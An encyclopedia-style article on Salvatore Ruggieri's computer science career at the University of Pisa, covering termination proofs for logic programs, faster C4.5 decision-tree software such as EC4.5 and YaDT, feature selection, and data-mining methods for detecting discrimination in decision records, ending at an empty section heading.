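# Salvatore Ruggieri's career in computer science at the University of Pisa

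## Education, posts and early work on logic programs

Salvatore Ruggieri is a full professor of computer science at the University of Pisa, where he also took his degrees. He began in the theory of programming, proving properties of programs written as logical rules. Around 2000 he moved into data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large collections of data, and wrote fast software for building classifiers, which are models that learn from past cases to assign new ones to classes such as good or bad credit. In 2008 he began studying discrimination, first by looking for it in records of decisions. He later studied the fairness of automated decisions and ways of explaining them.

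### Degrees and posts

Ruggieri wrote his 1994 master's thesis, in Italian, on formal methods for developing logic programs. His doctoral thesis, *Verification and validation of logic programs*, followed in March 1999. His University of Pisa publication list includes both. According to his university home page, *Salvatore Ruggieri*, the Italian chapter of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science gave the doctoral thesis its prize for the best in the field.

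By about 2015 he was an associate professor and directed the master's programme in Business Informatics, according to a speaker biography at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. His University of Pisa staff profile, *Salvatore Ruggieri*, gives December 2016 as the date he became full professor, and in late September 2026 it still listed him as coordinator of Italy's national doctorate in AI for Society.

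Outside the university, he was treasurer of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence from 2003 to 2007 and programme chair of its 2014 symposium in Pisa. From 2010 to 2014 he coordinated ENFORCE, a national project for young researchers on legal and computing methods for protecting privacy and the right not to be discriminated against. In January 2020 he was programme co-chair of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Barcelona, then known as FAT* and now as FAccT. He later sat on its steering committee.

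### The KDD Lab

Ruggieri is a senior member of the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), which the university's computer science department started with an institute of Italy's National Research Council. The department's partners in the lab are now the council's Institute of Information Science and Technologies (ISTI) and the Scuola Normale Superiore, a separate university in Pisa that joined later.

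Sources differ on when the lab's work on data mining began. The KDD Lab's profile *Giannotti Fosca* gives 1994 as the founding year and describes the lab as one of the earliest in the field, while the KDD Lab home page dates the group's first approach to data mining to 1999. The lab existed under its present name by July 1999, when Pedreschi (1999) announced its web pages in a data mining newsletter. The announcement, *new web site*, also describes a plan for a system built on "a logic database language", in which users would query data and mine it with the same kind of rules. Data mining was therefore closer to the earlier work of researchers trained in logic programming than the titles of their papers suggest.

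Fosca Giannotti and Dino Pedreschi lead the lab together. Giannotti, now a professor at the Scuola Normale, works on human mobility, social networks and privacy. Pedreschi took his doctorate at Pisa in 1987, and the KDD Lab's profile *Pedreschi Dino* lists logic programming and formal methods among his topics. He was Ruggieri's co-author on most of the main results below. Franco Turini, the third senior figure, had a background in the design and semantics of programming languages. He directed the computer science department from 1996 to 2002 and again from 2010 to 2016, according to the KDD Lab's profile *Turini Franco*. From 2008 he wrote the discrimination papers with Ruggieri and Pedreschi.

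### Proving a logic program correct

A logic program is a set of logical rules, which a computer runs by searching for a proof of a query. The usual small example joins two lists:

```
append([], Ys, Ys).
append([X|Xs], Ys, [X|Zs]) ← append(Xs, Ys, Zs).
```

Capitalised names are variables, [] is the empty list, and [X|Xs] is a list with first element X and remainder Xs. By the first rule, joining the empty list to Ys gives Ys. By the second, if joining Xs to Ys gives Zs, then joining [X|Xs] to Ys gives X followed by Zs.

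Suppose the query is append([a,b], [c], Zs). Only the second rule fits, so the computer sets X to a and is left with the subgoal of joining [b] to [c]. The second rule fits again, leaving the subgoal of joining [] to [c]. The first rule solves this, and the answer is [a,b,c]. The same two rules also work in reverse, so the query append(Xs, Ys, [a,b]) produces the three ways to split [a,b] in two.

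A logic program needs a correctness proof even though its rules are already statements in logic. *Current state-of-the-art*, an unsigned text hosted by Brunel University, attributes the absence of any widely recognised proof method for logic programs to the "naïve view" that they need no proof. In append, for example, the first rule puts no condition on Ys, so append([], 7, 7) follows from the program although 7 is not a list. The program is correct for the queries its author had in mind, and a proof has to state which queries those are.

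Pedreschi and Ruggieri presented a method for verifying logic programs in "Verification of logic programs" (1999). In their *Guest editors' introduction* to the same journal issue, Bossi and Deville (1999) describe the method as a unifying framework in the style of Hoare's logic. Tony Hoare devised this logic for conventional programs. The programmer writes a precondition that holds before a piece of program runs and a postcondition that must hold afterwards.

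For append, a suitable precondition is that the first two arguments are lists, and the postcondition is that the third is their concatenation. A proof in this style checks the rules one at a time. The first rule is immediate. For the second, if [X|Xs] and Ys are lists, then Xs is also a list, so the subgoal meets the precondition. If the subgoal then produces the concatenation of Xs and Ys, putting X in front gives the concatenation of [X|Xs] and Ys, as the postcondition requires.

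This argument establishes partial correctness, meaning that any answer the program gives is right. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program terminates. The 1999 framework combined the two proofs, which earlier proposals had mostly treated separately. In 1996 Pedreschi and Krzysztof Apt taught a doctoral course at Pisa whose participants applied substantially the same method to longer programs, written for problems from a 1994 Prolog programming competition. In *Case Study on Verification of Logic Programs*, Ruggieri lists five of these projects, including one that he wrote with C. Renso.

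### Why the order of subgoals matters

While answering a query, the computer often has several subgoals left to prove, and a selection rule determines which one it tries next. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, always picks the leftmost. The choice does not affect which answers can be proved, but it can affect whether the search ends.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Smaus (2002), in *Classes of Terminating Logic Programs*, illustrate this with a query for the even numbers up to 100, which has two subgoals, "X is even" and "X is at most 100". Working from the left, the computer can reduce "X is even" to "X minus 2 is even", then to "X minus 4 is even", and so on forever, because nothing yet limits X. If it starts with the second subgoal, each step lowers the remaining bound, from 100 to 99 to 98. The whole search is then finite, as long as the test for evenness waits until that subgoal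 has filled in enough of X. Similarly, when a user gives their program for permuting a list the result and asks for the original list, it runs forever if it works from left to right but stops if it works from right to left.

The usual way to prove termination is with a *level mapping*, which assigns a natural number to every subgoal that contains no variables. If the number falls whenever a rule replaces a subgoal with new ones, the search must end, since a natural number cannot fall forever. For append, the level mapping can be the length of the first list, because each call shortens that list by one. It can also be the length of the third list, or the smaller of the two lengths, which covers queries in which either list is known.

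Pedreschi and his co-authors used this idea to combine scattered results in one classification. Their six classes differ in how much is assumed about the search order.

| Class | What must be finite | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong termination | The search under every selection rule | append, with the first or third list known |
| Input termination | The search under every rule that waits until a subgoal's inputs are sufficiently filled in | Even numbers up to 100 |
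| Local delay termination | The search under every rule that takes the newest subgoals first, and only once their level has a bound | Permuting a list in reverse |
| Left-termination | The search under Prolog's left-to-right rule | Paths in a network without cycles |
| ∃-termination | The search under at least one rule | A producer and a consumer of messages |
| Bounded nondeterminism | The number of successful proofs | A number both even and odd |

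Strong termination implies left-termination, left-termination implies ∃-termination, and ∃-termination implies bounded nondeterminism. None of the converses holds. Input termination and local delay termination lie between strong termination and left-termination only under further assumptions about how data flow through the program. Much of the survey covers other people's theorems, and Ruggieri's own contribution is mostly in the lower half of the table.

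Apt and Pedreschi had introduced a criterion for the left-to-right rule, called acceptability, in 1993. It uses a model of the program, which is a set of facts that satisfies all its rules. The level needs to fall from the head of a rule to a subgoal in its body only when everything to the left of that subgoal is true in the model. This matches Prolog, which reaches a subgoal only after solving the ones to its left.

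A level mapping had to give every variable-free subgoal a finite number, even one that nobody would want to run. The 1993 criterion therefore could not handle, for instance, a program that looks for a path through a network. Such a program works well if the network has no cycles but may run forever if it has one.

Ruggieri solved this by allowing infinity as a level and counting it as greater than everything, including itself, so the unwanted cases satisfy the condition automatically. For networks without cycles, the level is the length of the list of links, plus one, plus the number of points reachable from the current one. That last number falls with every link the search follows. Allowing infinity made acceptability an exact test. A program and a query stop under the left-to-right rule if and only if some extended level mapping and some model make both acceptable.

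### Fair search, and programs that no order can stop

A logic program may run forever when its subgoals are selected from left to right, but stop when they are selected in another order. Ruggieri proved that a program and query stop under some selection rule exactly when they stop under every *fair* rule, meaning one that never leaves a subgoal waiting indefinitely. A programmer can therefore use any fair rule instead of searching for an order that works.

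The producer and consumer in the table show the effect of fairness. The producer generates a sequence of messages of any length, and the consumer accepts exactly n of them. Prolog may run the producer forever. A fair rule has to return to the consumer, whose counter eventually runs out and cuts off any sequence that is too long.

The matching proof condition, *fair-boundedness*, has two parts. If all the subgoals in the body of a rule are true in the chosen model, each must have a lower level than the head, which limits the length of a successful proof. If any subgoal is false, at least one false subgoal must have a lower level than the head, which limits how long the computer can take to discover the failure. The theorem had limited practical value because few logic programming systems of the time used fair selection rules.

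Some queries do not stop under any rule. For example, a program that defines even and odd numbers in terms of each other can be asked for a number that is both. There is none, but the computer can go on trying larger numbers indefinitely. Pedreschi and Ruggieri noticed in 1999 that such a query still has a finite number of successful proofs (here, zero), a property they called *bounded nondeterminism*. This makes it unnecessary to search beyond the length of the longest proof. They also showed that the first half of fair-boundedness characterises the property exactly.

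They then turned the observation into a program transformation. Every predicate receives an additional argument that serves as a counter, and each use of a rule with a body reduces it by one. For even and odd numbers, with s(X) standing for X plus 1, the result is:

```
even(s(X), s(D)) ← odd(X, D).
even(0, _).
odd(s(X), s(D)) ← even(X, D).
```

Once D reaches zero, the first and third rules no longer apply, so the new program stops from any starting value and under any selection rule. The harder part of the theorem is that if the proof of bounded nondeterminism gives the query a bound k, and the counter starts at k − 1, every successful proof in the old program corresponds to exactly one in the new. With a lower starting value, the program still terminates but may miss some answers.

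All of this depends on finding k, but Ruggieri proved in his doctoral thesis that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is acceptable, fair-bounded or bounded. Automatic tools can therefore only look for sufficient conditions. In *Bounded nondeterminism of logic programs*, Pedreschi and Ruggieri (2004) sketched how to adapt one such tool, but found that it would not scale to medium or large programs because it could not break the proof into separate parts. They offered a modular version for programs in which each subgoal receives its inputs from earlier ones. Pedreschi and colleagues regarded the programs rewritten with counters as "of purely theoretical interest" and thought that a real system should build the counting into its compiler or interpreter.

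The same ideas led to a testing tool. Ruggieri (2000), in *Decidability of logic program semantics and applications to testing*, defined testing as checking whether a given finite set of facts belongs to a program's formal meaning. No procedure can decide this for every program. For a program bounded by a computable level mapping, however, the level of a fact limits the depth of any proof of it, so a search to that depth gives a definite yes or no. Ruggieri wrote the procedure as a Prolog program that takes other programs as input, and added a faster compiled version.

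He kept working on logic programs after he took up data mining. With Fred Mesnard he extended termination proofs to constraint logic programs, whose rules may contain conditions such as linear inequalities. Their joint work on linear constraints continued until 2010. Constraint logic programming was also the basis of his work in 2023 on REASONX, a tool for explaining the decisions of classifiers.

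## Faster decision trees and the move into data mining

Ruggieri's first data mining papers appeared in 2000 and 2001, while he was still publishing on the termination of logic programs. One, written with P. Becuzzi, M. Coppola and M. Vanneschi, was about running C4.5 on parallel computers. C4.5 is Ross Quinlan's widely used algorithm for building decision trees, which classify a case by a sequence of tests on its attributes. Ruggieri returned to C4.5 repeatedly over almost twenty years.

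### Web caching and KDDML

Another early project, with Giannotti, Pedreschi and others, applied data mining to web traffic. A web cache keeps copies of documents that users have requested, so it can supply them without fetching them again. When the cache is full, the usual policy, "least recently used", is to discard the document that has gone longest without a request.

This policy does not use patterns in what people request. If people who open one page usually go on to open another, for example, a cache could keep the second page whenever someone opens the first. Bonchi, Giannotti and colleagues (2001), in *Web log data warehousing and mining for intelligent web caching*, extended the usual policy with two kinds of model extracted from server logs, frequent patterns and decision trees. They built a prototype that stored the logs, mined them and simulated the resulting caches. Both approaches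 substantially raised the hit rate, the share of requested documents that the cache can supply itself.

Ruggieri later worked with Turini and A. Romei on KDDML, a more general system, which they described in a 2006 journal article. An analyst can use it to write a complex data mining process as a high-level query and run it. According to Ruggieri's software page, *Decision trees*, the system has a query language layered on top of a markup language.

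### How C4.5 grows a tree

C4.5 begins with a training set of past cases whose classes are known. It picks a test on one attribute, divides the cases by the outcome, and repeats this on each part. A part becomes a leaf, labeled with a class, when all its cases share a class or too few remain. Once the tree is complete, C4.5 prunes branches that add little to the tree's accuracy.

The choice of test depends on how far it reduces uncertainty about the class. Quinlan (1996), in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, gives the formulas. For a set of cases D, where p(D, j) is the proportion belonging to class j, the uncertainty (or entropy) in bits is:

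```
Info(D) = − Σj p(D, j) × log2 p(D, j)
```

With two classes, this is 0 if all the cases belong to one class and 1 if they divide evenly. A test T that splits D into subsets D1, D2 and so on has an information gain of:

```
Gain(D, T) = Info(D) − Σi (|Di| / |D|) × Info(Di)
```

The sum is the average uncertainty left after the test, with each subset weighted by its size.

Suppose six loan applicants reach a node. Those aged 30, 41 and 47 are classed as good, and those aged 22, 25 and 60 as bad. The classes are evenly split, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. C4.5 sorts the applicants by age and considers a cut halfway between each pair of neighbouring ages.

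| Cut | At or below the cut | Above the cut | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5 | 1 bad | 3 good, 2 bad | 0.19 |
| 27.5 | 2 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | 0.46 |
| 35.5 | 1 good, 2 bad | 2 good, 1 bad | 0.08 |
| 44 | 2 good, 2 bad | 1 good, 1 bad | 0 |
| 53.5 | 3 good, 2 bad | 1 bad | 0.19 |

The cut at 27.5 is the best. The two younger applicants are both bad, which leaves no uncertainty about them. The other four have an uncertainty of 0.81 bits and make up two thirds of the cases, so the gain is 1 − (4/6 × 0.81), or about 0.46.

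In the finished tree, C4.5 replaces 27.5 with the greatest age below it in the training set, counting cases that went down other branches. If the training set includes an applicant aged 27, the test becomes "age at most 27".

C4.5 has to compare age with the other attributes before choosing it. Choosing by gain alone would favour tests with many outcomes, since a test that put every case in its own subset would remove all uncertainty. By default, C4.5 therefore divides the gain by the information in the split itself, which is 0.92 bits for a split into subsets of two and four cases.

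Numerical attributes have a further advantage, because C4.5 can choose the best of many cuts. Release 8, the version Ruggieri built on, corrects for this by subtracting log2(N − 1)/|D| from the gain, where N is the number of distinct values at the node. For the six applicants, the penalty is 0.39 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.07. On twenty datasets, Quinlan found that Release 8's trees were on average 12% smaller than those of the previous release and made 4% fewer errors.

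### Where the time goes

Two steps in this procedure are slow. At every node, C4.5 sorts the cases once for each numerical attribute, including those it doesn't end up using. It also converts the chosen cut into a value from the training set, which the original program did by searching the whole set, even at a node with only a few cases. If the six applicants came from a file of a million, C4.5 would look through a million ages to replace 27.5 with 27.

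Ruggieri worked out the running time of each part of C4.5 and then rewrote the slow parts. He announced the result in a data mining newsletter, in *The EC4.5 System* (Ruggieri, 2000), and the full account followed two years later. EC4.5 uses binary search to find the threshold. It compares 27.5 with the middle value in the sorted list of ages, discards the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeats. Searching a million ages this way takes about twenty comparisons.

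The program also chooses, at each node, the fastest of three ways to find the best cut:

- Quicksort, the method in C4.5, puts the cases in order by comparing their values.
- Counting sort tallies how many cases have each value and works out their positions from the tallies. This suits a node where many cases share a limited range of values.
- A version of an algorithm called RainForest, adapted to data held in main memory, does not sort the cases at all. It relies on the fact that the gain depends only on how many cases of each class have each value.

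Only one of the three strategies used binary search in the 2000 announcement, but all three did in *Efficient C4.5* (Ruggieri, 2002). EC4.5 builds exactly the same trees as C4.5, up to five times faster, so users could switch to it without checking whether their classifiers had become less accurate.

EC4.5 was a set of patches to Quinlan's C program. In October 2002, Ruggieri announced YaDT, a replacement written from scratch in C++ for Windows and Linux (Ruggieri, 2002). *YaDT: Yet another Decision Tree builder* (Ruggieri, 2004) compared it with C4.5, EC4.5, the popular data mining collection Weka, and the less well-known dti and Xelopes. In later work with two colleagues, he reported that YaDT was up to ten times as fast as C4.5 and used a third of the memory.

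YaDT normally grows a tree level by level. Each node holds a list of case numbers and weights, which YaDT frees as soon as it has passed the cases to the node's children. Ruggieri maintained the program for many years. Version 2.3.0, from April 2020, has a Python interface and can also build random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. On his software page, Ruggieri still offers the EC4.5 patch but recommends YaDT instead.

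### Using several processor cores

By about 2010, processors were gaining speed mainly by adding cores, which a program written for one core cannot use. In *Decision tree building on multi-core using FastFlow*, Aldinucci, Ruggieri and Torquati (2013) used FastFlow, a library for parallel programming, to adapt YaDT to multi-core processors with few changes to its code. They wanted to speed up interactive analysis, in which a user rebuilds parts of a tree and expects an almost immediate answer. They also wanted to speed up boosting, which builds a long series of classifiers, each of which may depend on the errors of the ones before. Because these classifiers must be built in sequence, the only way to save time is to build each one faster.

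The obvious approach is to process different nodes at the same time. One thread, the emitter, assigns nodes to worker threads. After a worker finds the best test for a node, the emitter creates the node's children and gives each to the worker with the fewest cases waiting. This produced speed-ups of only 1.16 to 3.6 on a machine with eight cores.

The reason is that no node can start before its parent has finished. However many cores there are, the tree takes at least as long as its most expensive path from root to leaf. If t(n) is the time to process node n, the least possible time for the tree below it is:

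```
lb(n) = t(n) + the largest lb(m) among the children m of n
```

A lopsided tree, with most of its cases along one path, therefore gains little from extra cores. Aldinucci and colleagues measured the minimum running time this imposed for each dataset and found that their program took at most twice as long. Better scheduling could not have helped much, so they needed smaller units of work.

They divided the work at large nodes by attribute, so that different workers could compute the gains of different attributes. Small nodes are not worth dividing. The most effective of three rules for choosing which nodes to divide was to divide a node when c × r² exceeds the number of cases in the training set, where r is the number of cases at the node and c is the number of attributes. With ten million cases and nine attributes, this applies to nodes with more than about 1,050 cases.

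The change made the most difference to p53Mutants, a dataset with 5,408 attributes and a tree of only 167 nodes. Its speed-up went from the smallest of all the datasets to the largest. With seven workers on the eight-core machine, the time to grow its tree fell from 96 seconds to 15. On a twelve-core processor, the speed-ups across the datasets ranged from 3.63 to 10.13.

These figures compare the parallel program with YaDT on a single core, while the fivefold gain of EC4.5 and the tenfold gain of YaDT are relative to Quinlan's C4.5. All are best cases, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total improvement.

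### Enumerating every distinct tree

Fast tree building made it practical to build very large numbers of trees. Ruggieri used this to study feature selection, the problem of choosing which attributes to give a classifier. Leaving some out can make a tree simpler and more accurate. But n attributes have 2ⁿ subsets, so most methods try only a small fraction of them.

But many subsets lead to the same tree, because removing an attribute that a tree does not use does not change the tree. In *Enumerating Distinct Decision Trees*, Ruggieri (2017) used this fact to design an algorithm that finds every distinct tree exactly once.

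Suppose that the attributes are age, income and postcode, and that postcode is useful only when neither of the others is available. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. It builds a tree from all three attributes. The tree uses age and income, so the subset without postcode would give the same tree and needs no separate attempt.
2. It removes age and requires income to appear. The new tree uses income alone.
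3. It removes income instead and makes age optional. The new tree uses age alone.
4. It removes age as well, which leaves a tree that uses postcode.
5. It removes postcode, which leaves a single leaf.

The eight subsets give five distinct trees, and the algorithm has built only those five. In more complicated cases it can reach the same tree by two routes. To avoid duplicates, it discards any tree that fails to use one of the required attributes, because the same tree will turn up elsewhere in the search. It therefore does not have to store every tree it has found, of which there could be exponentially many, and never needs to hold more trees at once than there are attributes.

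To save more time, the algorithm rebuilds only the parts of the tree that used a removed attribute, and it removes attributes in an order chosen to avoid duplicate trees. In the 2017 experiments it built as many as 35% more trees than necessary, but a better order in 2019 reduced the excess to at most 0.035%.

The method requires that an attribute's score not depend on which other attributes are available. Information gain meets this condition, but the standard form of C4.5 does not, because it considers only attributes with at least average gain, and removing one attribute changes the average. Ruggieri therefore used information gain in his main experiments.

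One of the 2017 tests used Anneal, a dataset of 898 cases. Ruggieri put the number of trees in an exhaustive search at 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. The 2019 paper lists 38 attributes, which would halve that number. His algorithm finished in less than 270 seconds when it left nodes with fewer than eight cases unsplit.

### Exact search against a simple heuristic

Ruggieri (2019), in *Complete Search for Feature Selection in Decision Trees*, then searched for the best feature subset without building every distinct tree. Before exploring a group of subsets, the algorithm removes the parts of the current tree that could change and assumes their replacements will make no errors. If even this optimistic estimate does not beat the best tree so far, the algorithm skips the group.

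He compared this exact search with backward elimination, a common heuristic. It starts with all the attributes and repeatedly drops the one whose removal gives the lowest error, until every removal makes the error worse. It can miss the best subset because it never reconsiders a dropped attribute. Ruggieri had also made the heuristic faster by skipping trees he knew would be duplicates. On Clean1, a dataset with 166 attributes, the running time fell from 20 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

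The main experiment covered 20 datasets. In each trial, Ruggieri set aside a tenth of the cases for a final test. He used 70% of the remainder to build trees and the other 30% to choose between subsets of attributes. Exact search finished within an hour on seven datasets. Of these, Sonar had the most attributes, 60, but only 208 cases. The table gives the average percentage of errors on these seven datasets.

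| Dataset | Choosing cases: heuristic | Choosing cases: exact | New cases: all attributes | New cases: heuristic | New cases: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.35 | 14.19 | 15.76 | 14.45 | 14.30 |
| Letter | 13.98 | 13.87 | 12.46 | 12.38 | 12.38 |
| Hypo | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Ionosphere | 5.78 | 2.12 | 11.40 | 9.77 | 11.29 |
| Soybean | 7.78 | 5.75 | 13.12 | 13.15 | 11.53 |
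| Anneal | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.61 | 2.14 |
| Sonar | 14.28 | 2.12 | 26.40 | 25.84 | 26.40 |

Exact search necessarily had the lower error on the cases used to choose among trees. That advantage disappeared on new cases, where exact search did better on Adult and Soybean, the heuristic did better on Ionosphere and Anneal, and the other three datasets showed no significant difference. The most extreme change was on Sonar, where an error of 2% rose to 26%, the same as the tree's error with no selection. Among so many trees, some will fit a small set of cases by luck, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them. Earlier researchers had reported this effect, known as oversearching, for other methods.

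Ruggieri added that oversearching makes the choice of attributes less stable. He measured how similar the tree's attributes remained when the training data changed slightly, on a scale where 1 means identical. For Sonar, the score was 0.15 with the heuristic and 0.03 with exact search. Exact search was more stable only on Adult and Letter, which have the fewest attributes. An analyst would thus learn little about which attributes matter from the "best" subset for a dataset like Sonar.

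He also tested OCT, a system by Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn that optimises the whole tree at once instead of choosing one test at a time. With trees limited to five levels, backward elimination had the lowest error on 16 of the 20 datasets and OCT on one. The comparison put OCT at some disadvantage because Ruggieri ran it with its default settings. He attributed its much better published results to tuning the penalty for large trees.

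Finding optimal trees is still a research problem. *Proper decision trees* (2025) puts the number of possible trees with K splitting rules at up to K! times the Kth Catalan number, which counts the shapes a tree can take. Ten rules therefore allow up to about 61 billion trees.

By 2019, a single decision tree was a poor choice if only accuracy mattered. A random forest of 100 trees did better on most of Ruggieri's datasets, and it cut the error on the Letter dataset from 12% to 4%. Ruggieri defended single trees because people can read them, and he later used them to explain the decisions of other models for the same reason.

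## Finding discrimination in records of decisions

A classifier trained on a bank's past loans learns whatever pattern the bank followed, including any prejudice. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied when rules found in a database would be discriminatory if a lender or public office used them. In *Data mining for discrimination discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) extended this work to finding discrimination in past decisions. An analyst supplies a set of old decisions, a list of groups that may have suffered discrimination and a criterion for unlawful treatment. The task is to find every context (a subset of the records, such as applicants for car loans) in which the treatment of one of these groups meets the criterion.

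Ruggieri and colleagues gave two reasons why existing methods were not enough. First, a bank may treat women and men alike overall and still rarely lend older women money for a car. Standard statistics can test for such a pattern once somebody suspects it, but attributes combine in too many ways for anyone to think of them all. Second, the records may leave out the attribute that matters, such as ethnic origin. They added that people generally saw data mining as a threat to fair treatment, and they wanted to show that it could help auditors and regulators.

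The subject was also close to privacy, which Giannotti worked on in the same lab. Someone attacking anonymised records combines them with outside knowledge to identify the people in them. An analyst can use much the same method to work out how a group fared when the records do not identify its members.

### Support, confidence and extended lift

The method uses classification rules of the form "if these attributes hold, then this class". A rule's *support* is the share of all records that have both the attributes and the class. Its *confidence* is the share of records with the attributes that also have the class. If 200 of 1,000 applicants want a used car, and 30 of those 200 have bad credit, the rule "used car, therefore bad credit" has a support of 3% and a confidence of 15%.

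To measure discrimination, Ruggieri and his co-authors divided a rule's conditions into a protected group A and a context B. They then compared the confidence for an outcome C with and without the group:

```
extended lift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)
```

In their invented example, 25% of people in New York City are assigned to the bad credit class, but 75% of black people there are, so the extended lift is 3. The analyst chooses a threshold, and any rule whose extended lift reaches it counts as discriminatory. The threshold has to come from law or policy because the mathematics does not supply it.

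The denominator covers everyone in the context, including the protected group, which limits how large the ratio can be. If half the applicants are women and the bank refuses only women, the extended lift is 2, whether the bank refuses all the women or only one in ten.

The measured discrimination also depends on which outcome is compared. In a set of German credit records, 96.3% of applicants who wanted a used car and had no checking account were in the good class. Among the women in this group who were married, divorced or separated, the figure was 84.6%. These women were 0.88 times as likely as the whole group to be in the good class, a seemingly small difference, but 4.15 times as likely to be in the bad class (15.4% against 3.7%). When there are only two classes, the stricter version of the test therefore uses the larger of the two ratios.

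### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Pedreschi and colleagues showed in 2008 that a classifier can discriminate by race even after race is removed from its data, if another attribute carries the same information. Their example was redlining, the practice of refusing credit to particular neighbourhoods.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 residents of a neighbourhood are in the bad credit class and that, according to the census, 80 of the 100 are black. Even if the five residents outside the bad class are all black, 75 of the 80 black residents are in it, or 93.75%. The rate for the whole city is 25%, so the extended lift for black residents of the neighbourhood is at least 3.75, although the bank's records do not include race.

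By the same arithmetic, at least 15 of the 20 other residents are in the bad class. The rule harms everyone who lives there, but the racial makeup of the residents turns it into a racial disadvantage. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination.

The general theorem covers a protected group that only partly overlaps with a neutral trait. Applying it requires knowing, from outside the records, how many people with the trait belong to the group and how many people in the group have the trait. Ruggieri and colleagues tested it on the German records by treating the protected attributes as missing. They chose applicants with a critical credit history, low savings, no checking account and nearly three years or more at their current residence. Among these applicants, 2.7% were in the bad class, compared with 16.7% of those aged about 30 or under.

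They then supposed that 95% of the young applicants were non-single women, and that at least 70% of the non-single women were young. Of every 100 young applicants, about 17 are in the bad class and 95 are non-single women. Even if the other five are all in the bad class, at least 11.7 of the 95 women are too. If none of the older women are, the rate for all non-single women in the context is still at least 8.6%. Dividing by 2.7% gives a lower bound of 3.19. The true value, which they could calculate by restoring the missing attributes, was 3.37.

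The bound depends heavily on the quality of the outside knowledge. If the analyst knows only that 90% of the young applicants are non-single women, the bound drops from 3.19 to 1.93. The larger experiments also favored the method, since they took 2.1 million background facts from the dataset under study, while Ruggieri and his co-authors expected a real analyst to have thousands. When they allowed only background facts with at most three conditions, the best inference gave two rules with a ratio of 2.45.

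They added a second theorem for attributes with two values, because the first gives no way to infer anything about women from rules about men. In one context, 90% of all applicants and 100% of German workers had good credit, so all the applicants with bad credit must have been foreign workers. If half the applicants were foreign, 20% of the foreign workers had bad credit, twice the overall rate.

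### Ratios that rest on three people

The German dataset has 1,000 records of bank account holders, each with a good or bad credit class. Ruggieri and his co-authors treated non-single women, people over about 52, foreign workers, and unemployed or unskilled non-residents as protected. With a minimum support of 1%, the program found 1.45 million rules that included at least one of these groups. Lowering the minimum to 0.3% raised the number to 20 million.

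The highest ratios appeared only at the lower settings. Older non-single women who wanted to buy a used car were in the bad class 6.06 times as often as everyone who wanted one. That rule had 100% confidence but 0.3% support, which is three people. Another rule, about older people with large savings, had a ratio of 9 and was based on two people.

If three applicants each had an independent 16.5% chance of bad credit, the average for used-car buyers, all three would have bad credit about once in 220 times. That would be fairly strong evidence for a suspicion someone already held, but a search through 20 million rules is bound to turn up coincidences of this size.

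*Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) answered part of this objection by adding tests of statistical significance, based on standard methods for comparing proportions. The 2010 article pointed out that courts customarily expect such tests, especially when a rule covers very few cases. But each test limits the risk of error only for the rule it is applied to. At the usual 5% level, 1.45 million tests could produce some 70,000 false alarms in data with no discrimination.

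Time and cost restrict an investigation to the rules at the top of a ranking, so in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) studied the measures that produce the ranking. Small groups remain a problem for tests of fairness. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* criticises comparing a measure with a fixed threshold as "statistically brittle", because it ignores sampling error, and proposes tests that take account of a group's size.

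A disparity that is not due to chance may still have a lawful explanation. *Discrimination Discovery*, an MPI-SWS lecture on the Pisan work, gives the example of an employer who turns down 58% of the women who apply. Of these applicants, 91% do not drive trucks, and the employer turns down 81% of all applicants who don't. If the job involves driving a truck, that requirement explains most of the refusals.

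Ruggieri's training in logic programming was useful here. *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) describes a system called LP2DD that extracts rules by data mining and then analyses them with legal concepts written in computational logic.

### Situation testing with past records

The rules had a more fundamental weakness in court because each compares a whole group with the average of its context, and the two may differ in skills, income or other lawful grounds for a decision. Ruggieri, Turini and Binh Thanh Luong, a doctoral student whom the other two supervised, therefore started from individuals instead in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (2011).

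In situation testing, investigators send out pairs of testers, for example a black and a white applicant for the same job, whom they have trained and equipped to appear equally qualified. If an employer regularly treats the two differently, a court can accept this as initial evidence of discrimination, which the employer then has to rebut.

The 2011 method looks for such pairs in past records:

1. It takes someone in the protected group who received a negative decision, such as a woman whom a bank refused a loan.
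2. It finds the k women and the k men most similar to her. The comparison uses only attributes that may lawfully affect the decision. For numbers, it measures the difference in standard deviations, and for categories, it checks whether they match.
3. It subtracts the share of refusals among the men from the share among the women. If the bank refused three of four similar women and one of four similar men, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.
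4. If the difference reaches a threshold, the method labels her as discriminated against.
5. It trains a readable classifier, such as a decision tree, on the labelled women to describe which of them the bank treated unfairly.

The last step gives an overall description instead of millions of separate rules. According to MPI-SWS, 60% of non-single women in the German credit data had a difference of at least 0.1. A C4.5 tree described the women above this threshold as having no dependents and asking for small amounts.

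The same labels can help to prevent discrimination. Before training a classifier, the method changes the negative decisions it labelled as discriminatory into positive ones. On census income data, this substantially reduced discrimination in the classifier's predictions and slightly lowered its accuracy.

The results depend on how "similar" is defined. The comparison cannot include attributes missing from the records, and the standard distance weights attributes equally even though some may matter much more to a lender than others. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) identifies the need to define a distance as a drawback of individual fairness measures in general, and describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns the weights from data. Ruggieri (2025) later helped extend the 2011 method with causal reasoning.

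### Gender in research funding

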